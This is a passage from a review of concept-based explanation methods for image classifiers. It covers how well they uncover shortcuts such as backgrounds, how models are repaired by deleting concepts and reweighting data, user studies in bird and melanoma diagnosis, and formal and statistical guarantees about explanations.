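| Heatmap | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Predicted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three shortcuts, which were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Concepts usually did worst, and were right only 53% to 65% of the time when the image being explained did not contain the shortcut. Some of the heatmaps from 3dshapes identified the network almost perfectly even though people could see nothing odd in them.

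This result only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose shortcuts the researchers already knew, and the networks in the test had the same shortcut. An auditor with one network and an unknown fault has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the information exists, so a better method might extract it. They also used a different method to obtain their concepts, so the results don't apply directly to TCAV.

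### How far discovery methods help

Discovery methods don't require the auditor to name the shortcut in advance. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) tested one such method, ACE, on microscope images of skin cancer. ACE cuts images into segments of several sizes, groups segments with similar activations and calculates a TCAV score for each group.

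Sauter and colleagues introduced known biases into the training data while keeping everything else the same. In one case, they made tumour tissue half as likely to appear in the sample. They report that ACE's concepts revealed four kinds of bias, including a feature unrelated to cancer that appeared with one class. However, they interpreted the charts by eye and knew which bias they had introduced. They also found the concepts less intuitive than those from everyday photographs; a cluster of pink tissue, for example, is harder to name than a patch of grass.

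When an auditor doesn't have the training data, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) can generate images to audit the classifier. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. The system adjusts the choice of words until the image strongly activates the chosen class. A vision-language model then describes the successful images and writes a report on the features the classifier seems to use. If images for "waterbird" keep including the sea, the auditor can check whether the classifier relies on the background.

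Carnemolla and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, whose shortcuts are well known, to test a method that relies on words and an image generator, Stable Diffusion. This reliance limits the faults the method can find. For example, few people would describe the faint trace that distinguishes one medical scanner's images from another's, and Stable Diffusion has probably never learned to generate it.

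The audit of "ox" is stronger evidence that discovery methods can find unknown shortcuts, because nobody had deliberately added the palm trees to the images. But a palm tree is easy to recognise in the crops. If a neuron responded to background blur, its crops would show blurred grass, walls and sky, and a person might call it "outdoors" or dismiss it as noise. Discovery methods have therefore answered part of Adebayo and colleagues' objection. They can find visible, compact features that an auditor had not listed, but the evidence that they can find subtle or widespread ones is much weaker.

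### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

To repair the network, Vitry and colleagues deleted the flagged concepts by subtracting them from each image's activations, then scaled the activations back to their original size. They measured accuracy in the worst group, the combination of class and shortcut that the network classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, this accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while deleting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random deletion gave 45.4% there, but the results varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak.

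Dreyer and colleagues had less success with their melanoma classifier. From the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer, they removed 40 that they had linked to artefacts. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the network was almost as sensitive as before to pasted plasters, rulers and red tints. Information about the artefacts was probably also spread across the other 472 neurons. Sensitivity fell sharply only when they removed training images with artefacts and retrained the network with artificial artefacts added at random, so that a plaster no longer predicted the diagnosis.

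*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compares these approaches in two kinds of bottleneck model. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score 10 to 30 written concepts. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by a set of similar image patches. Six people chose the concepts that seemed spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a dataset that tests how well classifiers perform when objects appear in different contexts.

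| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | Deleted, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, as when "harbor" still indicates water after "lake" is deleted. The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learned to use the others properly, which is a bigger problem for a model with only a few dozen concepts.

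Deletion can also remove most of the evidence for one class and little of the evidence for the other, and the model may then predict the second class for almost every image. Something like this may have happened when a language model chose the spurious concepts for CelebA. Deleting them reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far worse than guessing between two classes.

Ordinary retraining has a different weakness, because the training data still contain the shortcut. After users deleted concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from the CLIP-based model, Enouen and Galhotra retrained it on the same images. "Water" and "bamboo" then appeared among its most important concepts.

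### Changing the data as well as the model

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. It first records how strongly each deleted concept appears in every training image. It then gives each image a weight, chosen so that these concepts no longer predict the class. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to tell the copy from the original. If η is the probability that an image with a given label and set of concept scores came from the shuffled copy, then

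weight = η ÷ (1 − η)

Suppose the training set has 100 waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 95 of them on land. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the data, but would make up 25% if the labels were shuffled, so their weight is 25 ÷ 47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% and would also make up 25% after shuffling, so their weight is 25 ÷ 2.5, or 10. With these weights, the 95 waterbirds on water count as 50 images, and so do the five on land.

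Training can become unstable when a few images are weighted heavily, such as five images that each count ten times. CBDebug therefore also alters some low-weight images by mixing in pictures of the deleted concepts. It might add a patch of bamboo to a photo of a waterbird on water and keep the label the same.

This gave the best results in all four rows of the table, although the results varied widely. The 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting without the altered images did slightly better there, at 55.6%. When a language model chose the concepts for CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Some loss is expected, because a shortcut helps on images where it agrees with the label.

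After CBDebug, the top concepts for "waterbird" in the CLIP-based model included "duck-like body" and "orange wings" but no backgrounds. However, CBDebug retrains only this model's label predictor and leaves CLIP's concept scores unchanged, so the background can still affect the prediction if CLIP scores "duck-like body" higher whenever there is water in the picture. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.6%, more than 20 points above accuracy on the worst group, so the model probably still depended partly on the background. To measure how much, an auditor would have to put the same birds on different backgrounds and compare the predictions.

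## Do concept explanations help people judge a classifier?

Researchers who knew the methods well carried out most of the audits described so far. Studies of how other people use concept explanations measure at least three outcomes. The first is whether people make better decisions with a model's help, such as identifying more birds correctly. The second is whether their trust is justified, meaning that they follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The third, which is the one an auditor mainly needs, is whether they notice that a prediction is wrong or that the model relies on the wrong features.

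Decisions can improve even if the other two don't. Suppose someone identifies 73% of birds correctly without help, then copies every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time. Their accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but they haven't noticed any of the model's mistakes.

### Two sparrows and four kinds of support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, 342 people looked at ten photographs from CUB and decided whether each bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. A bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", had classified eight of the ten photographs correctly. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

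The study had four groups. One worked without help, and another saw the model's predicted species. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The last could click on a concept to change it and see whether the prediction changed.

| Support | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Predicted species | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
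| Species and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Species and concepts that users can change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last column follow from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by up to five points.

Both concept groups were significantly more accurate than the group without help, while the group that saw only the predicted species was not. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the species-only group, so the main comparison doesn't show that adding concepts to a prediction improves accuracy.

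Support helped only on the photographs that the model classified correctly. On the misclassified photographs, every group with support did worse than the group without it. None of these differences was significant, but an auditor would want the opposite trend.

The concept groups also had an advantage unrelated to the model's predictions. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups received a description of the six features and the species each one indicates. Part of their lead over the unaided group may come from this brief instruction in identifying sparrows.

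Uneven exclusions could also have made support look less useful than it was. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people who failed attention checks, 130 of them from the unaided group, and the unaided participants who remained may have been unusually careful. To refill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400, although the results for those 400 alone were similar.

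### The people who never changed a concept

Of the 86 people who could change concepts, 30 never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded those 30, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the species (p = 0.049), and is the study's best evidence that concepts help more than a plain prediction.

Once people who didn't click on concepts are excluded, though, the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who click on concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully. The species-only group presumably included some less engaged people too, but the researchers couldn't identify and remove them because that group had nothing to click on.

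Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement in their other experiment, which used emails. But the email results did improve somewhat. Compared with no help, changeable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.65 before the exclusion and 2.04 after it for emails, and by 1.98 and 2.69 for birds. Self-selection could therefore account for a good part of the gain.

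Active users were significantly more accurate than the species-only group on photographs that the model had classified correctly. On photographs that it had misclassified, their accuracy was 65%, which was not significantly higher than the species-only group's, so the result does not show that active users were better at catching the model's mistakes.

Participants could find errors in individual concepts. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. They were also more accurate on photographs where they changed something (88%) than on those where they didn't (79%). But they chose which photographs to make changes on, and may have chosen those where the bird's features were easy to see. In a fairer test, a random half of the participants would be asked to check every concept.

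The study also tested corrections under favourable conditions. The researchers chose photographs that showed every relevant body part, and the label predictor was always right when given the dataset's own concept labels.

The email experiment gave clearer evidence that concepts can help people resist a wrong prediction. Its 363 participants had to recognise fraudulent emails, and the concepts included "time pressure". When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction. But they did not do significantly better than people who had no help, so the concepts may only have offset the harm done by the wrong prediction. People who could change the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than those who saw only the prediction.

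### Real corrections

Real users make mistakes when they correct concepts, unlike Koh and colleagues' simulated experts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from a bottleneck model that got 70% of them right. Seven of the 12 changed at least one of the model's 22 concepts. Those seven were 78.6% accurate and the other five were 78.0% accurate, but a study this small could have missed a real difference.

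In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They played significantly better when they saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, than when they saw only its suggestions. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

Corrections usually made the concept scores more accurate, but often did not improve the model's answers or made them worse. The main exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Corrections may have often failed to help partly because users changed only two or three concepts at a time, and those might not have been the ones with the most weight.

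Furby and colleagues also suggest that corrections helped the dermatologists judge how much to trust the model. The dermatologists agreed with its original diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they made no corrections and 65.6% of the time when they made some. The second figure is closer to the model's actual accuracy of 70%.

This is weak evidence of justified trust, because the dermatologists may have made corrections only where they already disagreed. Even if their rate of agreement matched the model's accuracy exactly, that wouldn't be enough. If a model gets seven of ten diagnoses right, someone who accepts seven could still have accepted all three wrong ones.

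### Confidence and accuracy in melanoma diagnosis

A larger medical study found that explanations raised doctors' trust much more clearly than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of the signs dermatologists use. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that named the signs and outlined them on the image.

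The clinicians' average accuracy, weighted equally between melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant gain. Yet compared with seeing the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's by about 18%.

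The explanations didn't help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses. Clinicians agreed with the model's mistakes 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, although the increase was not significant. Their trust was about the same whether the model reported high or low confidence. An organisation that judged the explanations by a trust questionnaire would have considered them successful without learning whether that trust was justified.

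Explanations did more for accuracy in a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which tested an improved version of the model with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images. Accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference that amounts to roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

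The earlier null result therefore may not hold for every model or group of doctors. But the dermatologists in the follow-up saw each image first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. Both studies also combined named signs with outlined regions, so their results don't isolate the effect of the concepts.

The wider medical evidence has similar weaknesses. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. They report that concept-based methods were associated with improvements in several studies, but describe this body of research as "methodologically fragile". They excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

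### How many concepts can people handle?

Models with hundreds of concepts may be impractical for a different reason. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts appeared in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and the workers then guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

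| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy at predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The second column is the share of the concepts present in an image that participants noticed. For the concept groups, the last column uses the class with the highest score according to their answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so both kinds of explanation were informative. But concepts took longer and were hardly better than examples. The test was also easy for concepts, because the researchers used only images where the correct concepts led to the model's actual prediction.

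Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' stated preferences. When participants weighed simplicity against how often an explanation matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. They didn't test how well people perform with more than 32 concepts, and participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output barely changed between 8 and 32. The drop in recognition is a better reason for short lists, since an auditor who overlooks a concept in an image can't confirm that the model detected it correctly.

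Later studies don't establish a better limit. Partly because of this earlier work, Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list, but neither study varied the number of concepts. With six concepts, Bogani and colleagues found no significant overall advantage over a plain prediction, so a short list isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Trained auditors with more time might cope with longer lists than online workers doing a quick paid task.

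### Not minding the background

People may not see a classifier's use of an irrelevant feature as a fault, even when an explanation reveals it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated classifier labelled each situation dangerous or not dangerous. The researchers explained each label by showing five other images that the classifier supposedly treated as similar.

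If a feature matched the original photograph in all five images, that suggested the classifier was using it, whereas variation suggested the classifier was ignoring it. The researchers varied three relevant features (the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action) and one irrelevant feature, the scene's background. Participants rated the classifier's performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
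|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants sensibly preferred a classifier that seemed to use the relevant features. Their ratings for varied backgrounds and for the same background did not differ significantly, though they should have preferred varied ones, because a classifier that relies on the background may fail in a new place. The two ratings differed by less than five points for 40 of the 59 people, while 14 preferred the same background and five preferred varied ones.

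When distance varied, participants on average gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. In those cases they were rewarding an apparent shortcut, which is the fault an auditor would look for.

An introductory video had told participants that images could be too similar and that this might mean the classifier would fail on other images, so a lack of warning doesn't fully explain this. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether the features shown were relevant to danger, and so ignored the background.

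The study is limited as evidence about audits because the participants were not railway or AI specialists, the classifier wasn't real, and nobody asked them directly whether the classifier used the background. A named concept such as "gravel" might also be easier to question than a repeated scene. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people detect biases, but those explanations mostly showed isolated features such as a watermark.

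Approval from non-specialists is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses the right features. An organisation that relies on such reviewers should at least ask them which features the explanation shows and whether each one ought to affect the answer, rather than ask for an overall rating. We do not know whether those questions would be enough. A feature repeated across the images in a real explanation, such as sunny weather, may also be much harder to spot than an identical background.

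### Audit tasks that remain untested

Many user studies measure only whether people find an explanation reasonable. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which introduced a new bottleneck method, participants judged whether explanations described visible features and had a clear causal link to the prediction. The researchers used only images the models had classified correctly, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations help people notice a mistake.

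*Clarity* (2026) set a task closer to auditing, asking people to judge from the displayed concepts alone whether a model's prediction was correct. But a prediction can be correct even when the model relies on the wrong feature. DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray network, for example, could classify an image correctly because of the image's laterality marker, and someone checking only for wrong predictions would miss the problem.

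Some evidence suggests that people can pick out a suspicious feature once an explanation names it. For example, the six people who chose concepts for Enouen and Galhotra to delete picked out backgrounds such as "forest". Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose concepts to remove from a model after the data had changed, and their choices worked better than random removal. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, however, TCAV results were enough only when they came with a warning about shortcuts.

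None of these studies tested whether professional auditors could find an unknown shortcut in a long list of discovered concepts, or whether they could recognise from a bottleneck's scores that the scores leak information or depend on the wrong part of the image. The studies also did not test what auditors conclude when TCAV gives opposite results at two layers. A direct test would give auditors several classifiers, only some with a planted shortcut, and compare how many faulty and sound classifiers they reject with and without concept explanations.

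## What can be proved about a concept explanation?

People often accept a plausible explanation without noticing a fault in the model, so some researchers try to prove properties of explanations rather than rely on people's judgment. Every such proof depends on assumptions, and the fault an auditor is looking for may make one of them false.

### What follows from the architecture

As the sparrow example showed, a strict bottleneck with a linear label predictor gives the exact contribution of each concept score to a logit.

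The arithmetic would be just as exact if someone renamed the concept "streaked breast" to "grass", so an auditor has to check separately for leakage and for concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the image.

### Enough to keep a prediction, enough to change it

For an ordinary network, Canizales and colleagues look for sets of concepts that determine a prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction no matter which of the other listed concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction when all the other concepts are kept. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them also qualifies.

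Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a ship, and the list has three concepts. Sea contributes 3, a mast 2 and a dock 1. The network predicts "ship" whenever the concepts that have not been removed contribute more than 2.5 in total.

| Concepts kept | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not a ship |
| Dock | 1 | Not a ship |
| Mast | 2 | Not a ship |
| Sea | 3 | Ship |
| Mast and dock | 3 | Ship |
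| Sea and dock | 4 | Ship |
| Sea and mast | 5 | Ship |
| All three | 6 | Ship |

There are two abductive explanations, "sea" alone and "mast and dock" together, and two contrastive ones, "sea and mast" and "sea and dock". Erasing any single concept doesn't change the classification, so an auditor who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. The abductive explanation "sea" would be a warning that the network can classify something as a ship from its background alone.

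To confirm that "sea" is enough, someone has to check all four rows that include it. Each extra concept doubles the number of rows to check. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations for 20 concepts and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never undoes the original prediction, so they erase everything outside the set at once and check the result in a single run of the network. This assumption would fail if the photograph also showed a road, which contributes −2. Keeping only the sea still gives 3, so they would conclude from the single run that "sea" is sufficient. But keeping both the sea and the road gives 1, and the network no longer predicts "ship".

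Their tests give this assumption mixed support. They took sets that had passed the single run, restored up to ten random concepts one by one, and checked the prediction each time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the group of images. The tests deliberately focused on heavily erased activations, where failures are most likely. Even so, a "sufficient" set guarantees very little if the prediction holds in only 53% of checks. An auditor should treat each reported set as a candidate and test it by restoring other combinations of concepts.

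Contrastive explanations are better supported, because each comes from a run in which the network's prediction changed. Canizales and colleagues prove that the minimal contrastive sets are the same with or without the assumption. However, their faster search methods shrink a set by dropping one concept at a time, and could stop before reaching a minimal set if the assumption fails.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

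The experiments covered five image classifiers and lists of 150 to 300 concepts. A single image could have thousands of explanations, but for most groups of images tested, ten or fewer explanations covered every image in the group. The most widely shared explanations usually had only one or two concepts. For example, "harbour" was sufficient for some ships, and "forest" for some deer.

Other explanations were stranger, such as the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", which was one of the most common for ships. For some fields of crops, "fairy" alone was enough to explain the classification. The classifier may be responding to something odd in those images, or the direction named "fairy" may represent something else. The proof can't be used to tell which, because it takes the directions as given.

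To erase a concept, Canizales and colleagues translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, remove the concept's direction there and translate the result back. They checked the erasure with concept activation vectors trained on the classifier's own activations. A strength near 1 means the concept is present, and a strength near 0 means it is absent. In one network, erasing "horns" lowered its strength from 0.65 to 0.42, leaving much of it in place. In VGG19, an older network, translating the activations into CLIP's space and back raised the strength of "wings" from almost zero to 0.33 before any erasure. Erasing "wings" then lowered it only to 0.19.

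LEACE, one of the three erasure methods compared, has its own proof that no linear classifier can detect a concept in the activations after LEACE has removed it. The proof relies on labelled training images and doesn't rule out detection by a nonlinear classifier.

The list of concepts is another premise. With two of the three erasure methods, anything missing from the list stays in the activations. The experiments included only images whose prediction changed when all the listed concepts were erased together, since the others have no explanation in terms of the list. An auditor should count those other images, because they may reveal a shortcut. If DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray network still predicted COVID-19 after every lung finding was erased, it would have to be using something other than those findings.

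### Guarantees for neurons

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) use "concepts" to mean the individual activations that enter a network's last layer, whether or not a person could name them. They look for a prime implicant, a minimal set of activations that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take within a fixed range. This guarantee is stronger than that of Canizales and colleagues, who only allow the others to stay or be removed.

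The sparrow model can illustrate the difference, with its three concept scores in place of neurons. The song sparrow's lead is

lead = 6 × streaks − 3 × crown − 2 × eye line

and the scores for the photograph are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. If the crown and eye line can only keep their scores or drop to zero, streaks alone guarantee the prediction. If they can take any value from 0 to 1, the worst case is that both equal 1. The lead is then 4.8 − 3 − 2 = −0.2, so streaks are not enough. Fixing the crown as well gives a worst case of 4.8 − 2.7 − 2 = 0.1, which is enough. So does fixing the eye line instead, with 4.8 − 3 − 1.2 = 0.6.

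Finding the worst case doesn't require trying every combination of activations, because in a weighted sum the sign of each weight shows which end of an activation's range is worse for the predicted class. Hoarau and colleagues start with all the activations fixed and release them one at a time for as long as the predicted class still wins in the worst case. The explanation they get depends on the order of release. Releasing the crown first leaves streaks and the eye line fixed, while releasing the eye line first leaves streaks and the crown fixed. Both explanations are correct.

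The proof requires a linear last layer and activations with known limits. Many networks have no upper limit on their activations, so Hoarau and colleagues trained one that does, using pictures of cats, dogs and birds, and replaced its final layers with a single linear one. For other networks, the limits could be estimated from sample images, but the proof would then give only a statistical guarantee. An auditor has to confirm that the audited network itself meets these conditions, because a proof about a modified copy doesn't apply to the original.

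The sets were also too large to read. The average prime implicant contained between 354 and 434 of the 512 activations, depending on the rule for choosing which to release. They were this large partly because the guarantee covers combinations of activations that no real image would produce.

Hoarau and colleagues therefore turn each set into a heatmap, using existing methods that trace activations back to pixels. The proof guarantees that the chosen activations are sufficient, but it doesn't establish whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient or which feature of those pixels matters.

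### Betting on a concept

Statistical guarantees limit how often a method makes false claims. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test three kinds of claim about a concept and a model's output for a class:

- The output is related to the concept across many images.
- The output is still related to the concept once the other listed concepts are known.
- For one particular image, the concept's observed strength affects the distribution of the output, given some of the other concepts in that image.

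A concept can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the output for "dog" may be higher when there is a stick in the picture. If this is only because sticks tend to appear with dogs, knowing about the stick adds no information about the output once "tail" and "paws" are known.

The second test compares real records with fake ones. A real record contains the model's output for an image and the strength of every concept. To make a fake, the test replaces the strength of one concept, such as "stick", with a random value plausible given the image's other concepts. If the output is unrelated to "stick" once the other concepts are accounted for, the real and fake records follow the same distribution, so no method can reliably tell them apart.

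The test bets that it can. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each image:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

The payoff lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the real record resembles earlier real records more than the fake one does. With a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4, wealth grows by 20%, and 17 such wins in a row would raise wealth above 20.

If there is no relationship, the game is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore stop and report the concept as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Checking after every image doesn't increase this risk, whereas it would with an ordinary significance test such as the one in TCAV.

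Testing many concepts requires higher thresholds. With 20 concepts, the first one reported must reach 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. These thresholds keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the reported concepts, at or below 5%.

False alarms stayed within the limit on artificial data, where Teneggi and Sulam knew the exact distributions. They also tested a network that counted coloured digits. By design, the number of green fives was related to the number of red threes only in images with orange threes. The test for individual images detected this relationship, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the red threes.

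For real photographs, nobody knows exactly which values of "stick" are plausible given the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam estimate this from data, so the 5% limit is only as reliable as the estimate. Failing to find a relationship also proves little. One version of the second test almost never detected even a strong relationship, because it compared records in too simple a way.

A statistical relationship between a concept and the model's output doesn't show that the model uses the concept either, because the concept may only accompany something the model uses. Teneggi and Sulam prove a version of this for linear classifiers, whose output can be statistically related to a concept direction they don't use. Accounting for other concepts helps only if they are on the list. If an X-ray network relied on an unlisted laterality marker that usually accompanied a lung finding, the lung finding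 could pass the second test.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a related method to screen the directions of a sparse autoencoder. It gives every direction a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, and fits one sparse classifier to the real and fake directions together. It keeps the directions whose weights exceed those of their knockoffs by a large enough margin. If 40 real directions outweigh their knockoffs by that margin and three knockoffs outweigh their real counterparts by it, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The kept directions are evidence that the activations contain information about the task, but an auditor still has to test whether the network uses it.

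### When learned concepts must match the intended ones

The methods so far take the concepts as given. Identifiability is a stronger property, which holds when every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this for models that learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into a label. One of its tasks is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended concepts are the ten digits, but a model can label every pair correctly by learning only whether each digit is odd or even. Its concepts then don't distinguish a 3 from a 7.

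For a version with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 unintended solutions when the model is given the correct rule, and about 100,000 when it has to learn the rule as well. Their main theorem states that if a task has no such solutions among models that give definite answers, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule. It makes three assumptions:

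1. The image determines the true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. The model can't become more confident in a label by spreading its probability over several combinations of concepts.

Photographs of birds often violate the first assumption, since a bird's tail may be out of view. The second is doubtful for CUB. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the true concept labels, and the best one identified only 37.5% of species. Counting the unintended solutions also requires knowing the correct rule and which combinations of concepts occur in the data. An auditor may know all this for a puzzle with digits, but will rarely know it for a medical classifier.

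The experiments agreed with the theory. The table shows results for bottleneck models trained without concept labels. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall.

| Task | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Add two digits (no unintended solutions) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Classify scenes of simple objects by a logical rule | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Labelling every concept in training largely solves the problem for the concept predictor, but not for the label predictor. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can succeed on these pairs by counting odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second value from the first, because the result is 1 exactly when the sum is odd. For an even digit followed by an odd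 one, this gives −1, which is wrong. With full concept labels, the label score was 0.97 on familiar combinations and 0.40 on the missing one. The score on the missing combination rose to 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true concepts and their labels.

The same could happen with birds. If crests and thick beaks almost always appear together, the label predictor can use either one, and accuracy on ordinary photographs won't show which. An auditor therefore has to check which combinations of concepts appear in the training data, and test the model on some combinations that don't.

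### Ten accurate models, different concepts

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that are about equally accurate. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search this set for bottleneck models that differ from one another. They train ten at once on top of a shared network, each with its own small set of adjustable weights. Training keeps the worst model's errors low and penalises similarity between the models' concept scores. A model qualifies if its combined error rate on classes and concepts is at most three percentage points higher than a reference model's, which corresponds to about 1.5 points for each.

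The researchers listed the ten most important concepts for each model and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. If every list contained the same concepts, the count would be ten.

| Models | Animal photographs (AwA2, 85 concepts) | Bird photographs (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to differ | 59 | 63 |
| Trained separately from different random starting points | 43 | 51 |

The bottom row matters more to an auditor because nobody deliberately made those models differ. Ordinary retraining alone changed many of the most important concepts.

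The models trained to differ also explained individual classes differently. One recognised beavers largely by what they lack, such as stripes and a desert habitat, while another relied more on their teeth and small size. A third gave weight to "jungle", which Feng and colleagues regard as spurious. All of them had predicted these concepts correctly, so checking concept accuracy would not have distinguished the doubtful explanation from the sensible ones.

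Fairness also varied among ten models that predicted with about equal accuracy whether a celebrity had wavy hair. The gap between younger and older people in how often the models recognised wavy hair ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A developer could choose the fairest model and lose almost no accuracy.

The same freedom would let a developer choose the model whose explanation looks most respectable. Feng and colleagues warn about this and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the models alongside the chosen one. They found only ten equally accurate models, and there may be infinitely many, so a concept that none of the ten relies on could still be important to another.

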